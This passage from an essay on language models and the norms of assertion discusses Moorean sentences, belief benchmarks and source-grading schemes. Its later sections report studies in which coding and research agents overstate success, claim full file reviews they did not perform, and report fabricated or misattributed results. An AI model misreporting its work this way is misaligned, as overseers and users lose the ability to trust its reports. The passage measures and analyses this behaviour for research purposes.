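| The gate is closed. She has no evidence and no view. | yes | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | no |
| The gate is closed and looked closed to her, but a feeling makes her believe it is open. | yes | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | yes |
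| The gate is open, as she knows, but her notes say it is closed and she is reading them aloud. | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |

The 0.38 in the second row comes from comparing the sentences that are true there. "The gate is closed" is true in three of the four situations, so a literal listener who hears it gives each a probability of 1/3. "I don't know" and the Moorean sentence are each true in two, so they give 1/2. The speaker's probability of choosing the Moorean sentence is then:

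(1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 0.375

The third row works the same way, so the pragmatic listener divides the probability equally between the two situations. This is wrong about the second, Moore's original case, because a speaker who cares only about truth will say absurd things if they are true. It also misses the fourth altogether, because such a speaker will never read out a false sentence.

Zheng and colleagues correct this by adding rules about what the speaker may say. The rule for reading aloud allows the sentence in the fourth situation, and the justification norm forbids it in the second, where Robin has no evidence about the gate. That leaves the listener with the third and fourth situations, as the last column requires. The belief norm would also forbid it in the third, because Robin believes the gate is open.

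The "yes" for the third situation is disputable. Zheng and colleagues defend it with the example of someone on a glass skywalk who has read the inspection reports but keeps stepping back from the edge. "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is" makes sense as an admission of fear. But a defender of the belief norm or the knowledge norm would say this person shouldn't flatly assert that the skywalk is safe.

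### What the models expected Robin to say

For the main experiment, Zheng and colleagues expanded the list to twelve situations, based on the models' suggestions of why Robin might say each sentence. Each model rated how likely Robin was to say each of the four sentences in each situation and, in separate prompts, how likely each situation was given what she had said.

The first set of ratings fitted the belief norm best for Qwen, Gemma and Haiku, and fitted the belief and justification norms about equally well for K2 with reasoning on. In the situation where the gate looks closed but a feeling makes Robin believe that it is open, Haiku's ratings gave these probabilities:

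| Sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| "The gate isn't closed" | 61% |
| "I don't know whether the gate is closed" | 20% |
| "The gate is closed" | 12% |
| "The gate is closed, but I don't believe that" | 7% |

So Haiku predicted that Robin would say what she believed, even though her evidence pointed the other way. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models follow a belief norm of assertion. That conclusion is too strong, because the prompt was about what Robin was likely to say, not what she was entitled to say. Someone who believes that a gate is open will probably say so, whatever the evidence. A model that followed the justification norm could make the same prediction.

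The second set of ratings did not match the first. When Robin said the Moorean sentence, the models often considered situations in which, by their earlier ratings, she would not have said it. In most of these, the gate was closed and she believed it was open. With reasoning off, the models considered 2 to 34 per cent of the situations that their first ratings had ruled out, depending on the model family. With reasoning on, they considered 27 to 58 per cent.

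Part of this mismatch comes from the scoring. Zheng and colleagues used a separate cut-off for each model to classify each probability as possible or impossible, because a model may rate an impossible sentence 1 out of 10 instead of 0. Haiku's 7 per cent therefore counted as zero. But the Moorean sentence was improbable in every situation, and a listener has to decide which situation best explains it. If the twelve situations are equally likely beforehand, Haiku's first ratings imply a probability of about 9 per cent for this one. Its second ratings gave 15 per cent, which is too high but doesn't contradict the first ratings.

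Other mismatches are harder to explain away. In one situation, a sign says that the gate is closed, but Robin has glanced at it and believes the gate is open. Qwen3.5-27B assigned almost no probability to her saying the Moorean sentence in that situation, yet it assigned the situation a probability of 10 per cent given that she had said the sentence.

The models' written reasoning also suggests that they relied on something other than Robin's state of mind. Zheng and colleagues used another language model to classify 1,741 reasoning traces by the steps they contained. When the prompt gave no background, the models rejected the sentence in 70 per cent of traces by citing a rule, either naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. When the background made the sentence acceptable, the models accepted it in most traces by reinterpreting the words, for example as a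 report of the contents of Robin's notes. None of the traces showed a model using her evidence and beliefs to work out what she could assert.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. Citing a rule is also not necessarily a shortcut, since Moore himself explained the paradox with a rule about what assertion implies. The better evidence of rote use is that Haiku cited the rule in every trace about the feeling-driven belief, and in about half of them rejected the sentence on that basis, although the prompt explained why Robin might say it. Even this is an error only if the justification norm is correct.

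### "I believe that…"

Understanding Moore's sentence requires keeping the rain separate from Robin's belief about it. The KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation) benchmark tests whether models can keep fact, belief and knowledge apart. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and their colleagues used its 13,000 questions, in 13 tasks, to test 24 models (Stanford University, 2025), and published the results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

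In one task, the user says "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true. In *Belief in the Machine* (2024), an earlier version of the study, 15 models were right 92.1 per cent of the time when the user's belief was true but only 54.4 per cent when it was false. When the false belief was someone else's, they were right 80.7 per cent of the time. Ignorance of the facts doesn't explain the published results either. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify* reports that the newest of the 24 models were more than 90 per cent reliable at judging whether statements were true.

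Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated this task with ten open-weight models, including several from the Qwen3.5 family. They used 500 true and 500 false claims and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. With "believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate on true claims than on false ones. The gap was 49 points with "am certain" and 50 with "vaguely remember". With "seriously doubt", the models were 14 points more accurate on false claims.

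Nguyen and Salim argue that the models instead answer whether X is true. In a sample of the models' reasoning, the models mainly checked the fact in 43 per cent of responses. On false claims, those responses were right 25 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the rest. They then added an instruction that either required or forbade fact-checking. The table shows accuracy on false claims.

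| User's wording | No instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

The models can evidently do much better than their ordinary answers suggest. But the right answer in this task is always yes, so an instruction that made a model more agreeable would produce the same improvement. Asking about a belief the user had not expressed would show whether the model had become better at recognizing the user's beliefs or only more agreeable. The low scores for "vaguely remember" are partly defensible, because people usually say that someone remembers something only if it happened, so a model that answers "no" when the claim is false may be using the word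 correctly.

Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports results from a different, stricter test of tracking other people's beliefs, which gives credit only if a model answers every version of a question correctly. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 and people scored 87.5, while the best model in 2023 scored 12.3. This is rapid progress, but it doesn't show how current models would answer a user who says "I believe" followed by a false claim.

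### Does a language model assert anything?

Philosophers disagree about whether a model's statements are assertions, and the answer depends largely on what an assertion is. Reto Gubelmann (2024) argued that language models cannot yet perform speech acts, while Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne (2026) place chatbots at "the edge of assertion".

On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asserting something means expressing a belief in it and an intention that the hearer believe it too. Anyone who doubts that models have beliefs or intentions will conclude that they don't assert anything. The philosopher C. S. Peirce held that people who assert something make themselves liable to penalties if it is false. A model cannot pay damages, and it is unclear whether losing its reputation would matter to it. On these views, a model's statement resembles Robin's reading from the worksheet,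 because it is worded as an assertion but nobody is expressing a belief or accepting liability for it.

The case that chatbots make assertions starts from the idea that an assertion is whatever the norm of assertion applies to. Someone who breaks the norm still asserts, just as someone who commits a foul is still playing football. People do seem to apply such a norm to chatbots. They ask how a chatbot knows something, object when it has made something up, and expect it to withdraw a mistake. Complaints alone don't show that a chatbot asserts, since people also complain about a thermometer that gives false readings, and a thermometer asserts nothing. But a chatbot can respond to a complaint by giving its reasons or retracting the statement, which is much of what people expect from someone who asserts.

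A chatbot can mislead readers whether or not its sentences count as assertions. If it writes that a concert was cancelled, readers will probably assume there is some basis for the claim, and how philosophers classify the sentence doesn't affect whether there is one.

### From Robin to the model's own statements

Every prompt in Zheng and colleagues' study was about a character called Robin. A model that predicts what Robin will say may follow different rules when it answers a user. Similarly, a habitual liar can know that people shouldn't assert what they disbelieve and still do it. Models don't always apply their own judgements either. GPT-4, for example, made false claims that it could usually recognise as false in a separate session.

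The prompts also told the models what Robin believed and what her evidence was. A model answering a user isn't given a description of its own beliefs or evidence. The closest thing it has to a belief is probably the answer it gives consistently without documents, and the closest thing to evidence is probably a document in the prompt.

Sun and colleagues' fact-checking experiment put belief and justification in conflict by giving models passages that contradicted their answers. Models that had been consistently wrong mostly failed to correct their answers when given an accurate passage, as if they were going by belief. But Llama 3 8B usually gave up a consistently right answer when given a false passage. Neither the belief norm nor the justification norm describes both results.

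## Citations and machine-checked evidence

A citation tells the reader where to look, which "80 per cent" does not. "The concert was cancelled, according to the venue's website" names the evidence for its own claim. So does a coding assistant's message that a repair works because all the tests passed. Claims like these can still go wrong in three ways:

| What is wrong | In the ticket example | How to find out |
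|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | The venue never published a notice | Look for it |
| The source exists but doesn't support the claim | The notice mentions only refunds | Read it |
| The source supports the claim but played no part in producing it | The notice announces a cancellation, but the model would have written the same sentence without it | Remove the notice and ask again |

The failure in the last row is Alfred's. It doesn't harm a reader who only wants to know about this concert, because the notice is good evidence regardless of how the model came to cite it. But a model that settles on a claim before looking for a source may do the same with a false claim, and it may leave out contrary evidence. Readers can't detect this from the text, so experimenters have to delete evidence and ask the model again, as in the fact-checking studies.

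### Sources that don't support the sentence

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, describes SourceCheckup, a test of whether the sources models cited supported their medical statements. Some statements with working links were not fully supported, even when the models had retrieved documents before answering. The article adds that a source can support a statement but still be inadequate for the reader's purpose. For example, a small trial in young men may support a statement about a drug but not be a good reason for an elderly woman to take it.

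Numbers can also have the wrong source. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) is about research agents, language models that use tools to run experiments and write up the results. It distinguishes numbers that no experiment produced from real numbers that the agent reports for the wrong experiment, metric or run. Searching the agent's logs for a number would expose the first kind of error but not the second. MLR-Bench, an earlier study that the paper cites, found fabricated or invalid results in about 80 per cent of the cases it inspected.

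In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often coding agents misreport their own work in everyday programming. They sampled 500 sessions between people and agents, obtained 435 reports by the agents on their work, and compared the claims in each report with the record of what the agent had done. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established. At least one claim was unfaithful in 162 reports, or 37 per cent. The share of individual claims that were unfaithful was probably much lower, since a typical report made about six claims that the researchers could judge.

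To find out what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues also analysed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In many of these, the agent had real evidence for something else:

| What the agent reported | What it had observed |
|---|---|
| A plugin "should start normally" | The plugin passed a 19-millisecond test with a stand-in for the real program. It hung when the user tried it. |
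| The new version is "deployed and healthy" | An older version passed a health check. |
| The code is "all clean" | A checking program had looked at 236 files and applied no fixes. |

Overstated success made up 69 per cent of the 339 claims. That figure covers only mistakes that a user noticed and the agent admitted, and unnoticed mistakes may be different.

The researchers then tested whether GPT-6 Astra, a very strong model, could find the unfaithful claims in the sampled reports, given the agent's record. It found 60 per cent when they simply asked it to look for some. When they had it pick out each claim and compare it with the record, guided by their list of common errors, it found 87 per cent and raised a smaller share of false alarms. The two methods differed in several ways, so we can't tell which change helped most.

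The stricter method could also be too strict. One agent reported that installing some software had created a file. The record showed that the file was missing beforehand and the installation succeeded, but nobody had checked for the file afterwards, so the detector flagged the claim. The researchers had accepted it because this installer normally creates the file. As with Koplik spots, whether the evidence supports the claim depends on background knowledge.

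### Work that agents did not do

Agents also report work they never did, which is equivalent to citing a source that doesn't exist. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five reviewing tasks, such as checking a payment service's code before release or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The files for each task were short enough for every model to read in full, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

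The researchers used the log of each agent's actions to determine which files it had read. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even a single line that appeared in no other file. Another language model then compared the list of files the agent had read with the agent's report. In 67.9 per cent of the runs, the agent had left at least one file completely unread. The table shows what the agents reported in those cases.

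| Model | Incomplete reviews | Of these: claimed to be complete | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 67.9% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.0% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78.0% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82.0% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it claims to be complete or fails to mention the gap. By this definition, 80.4 per cent of the incomplete reviews were misleading. The combined figure hides a large difference between models. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually left the gap out, while Claude Opus 5 either admitted the gap or denied it. Leaving the gap out is less serious than denying it, but the agents had been asked specifically about the gap.

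The researchers had also planted faults in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the faults, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file. The false claim didn't cause the extra misses, since agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77 per cent. But their readers knew that someone still had to check the remaining files.

These rates may not apply to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. But their lenient standard also misses some overclaiming. In 18 per cent of the runs where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the text, yet none of these runs could be counted as overclaiming.

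An agent can complete its task and still misreport what it did. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found false claims of completion from all five models it tested, even in runs that passed every check. Confirmed cases ranged from 17 for Claude Opus to 55 for Claude Sonnet. Newer models may do this less often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim to have completed a task.

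### Grading sources with justification logic

All these checks take place after the model has written its claim. A stricter approach is to accept a claim only if recorded evidence comes with it. Šekrst, whose Tuyuca example appeared earlier, proposed in 2023 that justification logic could serve as a "proof checker" for what language models write. Software would break a model's sentence into facts that it can check, search the web for each one, and attach a justification term that indicates the type of source:

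| Term | Type of source |
|---|---|
| t₁ | Highly credible sources, such as scientific journals and government pages |
| t₂ | Reliable sources that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia |
| t₃ | Reputable news outlets |
| t₄ | Social media |
| t₅ | Unverified websites, blogs and forums |

Šekrst rejects factivity, the axiom t:F → F, for sources like these. If it held, a single social media post claiming F would make F true. Šekrst also rejects the model's own confidence as a substitute for a source, because the model assigns high probability to the sentences it hallucinates too.

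The software would also use the other rules of justification logic. Under the application rule, if it already has strong sources for "A implies B" and for A, it doesn't have to search for B. For the proof-checking operation, it would repeat the search with a second search engine. Šekrst also uses the sum operation to raise grades, so two t₂ sources for the same claim would bring it closer to t₁.

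This last step is risky, because one web page may be copied from the other. It also fits poorly with Šekrst's own warning that having many justifications doesn't establish truth. The standard sum operation also doesn't make reasons any stronger.

Another weakness is that the paper's sample code grades a source by its web address alone, without checking whether the source supports the claim. In the paper's example, a model writes that the physician John Russell Reynolds was born in 1820, but the sample Wikipedia extract gives 1854. The code would still label the extract t₂, and a separate step would have to detect the conflict. Šekrst proposes the scheme but gives no test results.

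### From a table cell to a proof

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes EG-VAR, a working system that answers questions about tables. It labels an answer "verified" only if Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepts a proof of it. Lean can't check a table against the world, so EG-VAR takes the premises of its proofs only from recorded tool calls.

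One of Ren's questions uses a table about the tribunals of the Spanish Inquisition, which executed some people in person and others "in effigy", by burning a likeness. The question is how many more executions of both kinds there were in Córdoba than in Valencia.

| Tribunal | Executions in person | Executions in effigy |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba | 17 | 19 |
| Valencia | 2 | 0 |

EG-VAR answers it as follows:

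1. Before anyone asks a question, a curator writes rules for interpreting the table. One rule states that if a tool adds up a column for a given tribunal, the result is that tribunal's total.
2. A formal goal defines what would count as an answer. Here, it is a number N and four totals such that N = (a₁ + a₂) − (b₁ + b₂), with verified evidence for each total.
3. The model calls a tool four times, for example to add up the executions in person for Córdoba. Ordinary software does the calculation and issues an attested value, which is a record of the query, the table and the result, in this case 17. The model can't create such a record itself.
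4. The curator's rule turns each attested value into a claim about the world, such as "Córdoba had 17 executions in person".
5. The model proposes the answer 34 and a proof that combines the four claims.
6. Lean checks the proof, including the arithmetic: (17 + 19) − (2 + 0) = 34.

If the model had proposed 36 or skipped one of the Valencia totals, Lean would have rejected the proof. The model can then use Lean's error messages to try again. If it runs out of attempts, the system abstains.

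Ren compares this kind of evidence to a justification term, and the proof lists everything the answer depends on. If we remove one of the four attested values, the proof fails, so a verified answer passes the ablation test automatically. The proof doesn't show how the model found the answer. The model might have guessed 34 and constructed the proof afterwards, but the guess could not have been verified without the evidence. Anyone with the saved proof and the rules can also recheck the proof in Lean without the language model.

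### Why no rule raises a grade

EG-VAR has four grades of evidence: verified, supported, plausible and speculative. If E(g, w) means that there is evidence of grade g for the claim w, the only rule for changing a grade is:

E(g₁, w) → E(g₂, w), provided that g₁ is at least as high as g₂

Verified evidence can count as plausible, but never the other way round. Only attested values and the curator's rules can produce verified evidence. Ren suggests lowering a verified claim to "supported" if another source contradicts it. The language model's own claims can enter only as plausible or speculative.

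Without a rule for raising grades, a conclusion can't have a higher grade than its weakest premise. Suppose records verify that Ana's ticket was refunded, and the model adds the premise that refunds usually mean a cancellation. That premise is at best plausible, so "the concert was cancelled" is at best plausible too. If grades could rise, a guess graded as plausible might become verified after a few steps of reasoning.

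This also prevents copies of a claim from raising its grade, which they could do in Šekrst's scheme. But independent sources can't raise it either, even though they should make the claim more probable.

The grades, like the terms of basic justification logic, don't show how doubt accumulates, so a conclusion that needs ten plausible premises is itself graded plausible. Ren's experiments scored only verified answers and abstentions, so they provide no evidence on how well the lower grades work.

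### 120 out of 120

Ren tested EG-VAR on 120 questions from TableBench, a collection of questions about tables, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same model also answered them without Lean:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Table in the prompt, no tools | 107 |
| All tools | 113 |
| The same selection of tools as EG-VAR | 114 |
| EG-VAR | 120 |

For this test, EG-VAR received formal goals written in advance, so the model never had to work out what a question meant. The other methods had only the question in English. This advantage accounts for at least one of EG-VAR's six extra correct answers. One question was "Which time has the lowest local magnitude?", and the formal goal required a date, 27 November 1954. Without the goal, Sonnet answered 08:36, which is a reasonable reply to "which time". Most of its other mistakes were real errors, such as counting 40 people where the table had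 14.

In a second test, Sonnet had to translate the same questions into formal goals itself, as it would in ordinary use. EG-VAR then gave the expected answer to only 101 of the 120:

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Expected answer | 101 |
| A different but defensible reading of the question | 5 |
| An error in TableBench itself | 2 |
| Wrong translation | 4 |
| No answer | 8 |

Even if we count the defensible readings and the benchmark's errors as correct, EG-VAR's total is 108, lower than the 114 that Sonnet got with the same tools and no proof checking. But most of EG-VAR's remaining failures are missing answers, not wrong ones. It gave 4 clearly wrong answers, compared with 6 for Sonnet alone, including the ambiguous question about time. Lean therefore made little difference to the number of wrong answers on these questions, and its main benefit was a record that others can check.

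The four wrong translations, 3.3 per cent of the questions, are the most troubling failures because Lean accepted correct proofs of the wrong claims. One question asked for the average market value of the top five oil and gas companies. Sonnet's translation left out "top five", so EG-VAR verified an average of 241.6 for all the oil and gas companies in the table, when the right answer was 276.06.

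Ren gives a rate of 1.7 per cent (two questions in 120) for the stronger Claude Opus 4.7. But Opus attempted only the nine questions that Sonnet had mistranslated or failed to finish. The figure is correct only if Opus would have made no translation errors on the other 111, so its actual rate could be higher.

### Tables with false entries

Ren also altered entries in tables so that they contradicted well-known facts. Some changes were large, such as giving Egypt a population of 12. Others were small, such as lowering Mont Blanc to 4,500 metres so that Monte Rosa was higher. For each kind of change, the table shows how many of 20 questions got the answer that matched the altered entries.

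| Method | Large changes, Sonnet | Large changes, Haiku | Small changes, Sonnet | Small changes, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 16 | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| The same tools as EG-VAR | 16 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| EG-VAR | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 always followed the table, but the stronger Sonnet did not always do so. Asked whether Egypt or Yemen had the larger population, Sonnet looked up both entries, received 12 for Egypt and 25,252,000 for Yemen, and answered "Egypt". It gave the same answer in all three attempts, and in all three attempts when the question began with "According to the table below".

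"Egypt" is clearly wrong only if the question includes those words. Without them, the question is about the two countries themselves, and "Egypt" is a sensible answer because anyone who reads that Egypt has 12 inhabitants should suspect the table. EG-VAR's answer, "Yemen", matches the table and is labeled "verified", but it is false in the real world. The same is true of its other answers in this test, because Ren chose false entries that reverse the real comparisons. A perfect score therefore shows that EG-VAR follows its source and will verify a falsehood if the source contains one.

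Ren guarantees only that every verified answer rests on a real tool call and a valid proof, so a verified answer can still be false. Verified evidence for a claim doesn't turn the claim into a theorem, because Ren's code keeps claims about the world separate from the statements that Lean proves.

### Who checks the rules

The guarantee also depends on the curator's rules. Suppose a table lists each state once for every year, but a rule treats every row as a different state. Lean would accept a proof based on that rule, and the answer could be wrong even though the table and the translation were correct.

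Ren calls the rules "audited", but language models did most of the auditing. Claude Sonnet drafted the rules, GPT-5.4 reviewed them, and Lean checked that they were well formed. Ren looked at acceptance rates and recurring problems but did not correct individual entries. Anyone relying on a verified answer has to trust the rules behind it or read them. A curator has to write the rules only once for each table, but one table of country populations needed 63.

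A similar system could check some of what coding agents report. The software that runs an agent's commands can log every file the agent opens, and the system could accept a claim of complete review only if the log includes every file. This would block the false claims that Smyth and colleagues found. The plugin that hung is a harder case, because its test did take place and the log would confirm it. To infer "it should start normally" from "it passed a test with a stand-in", the system would need a rule linking the two, and a careful curator would not approve one.
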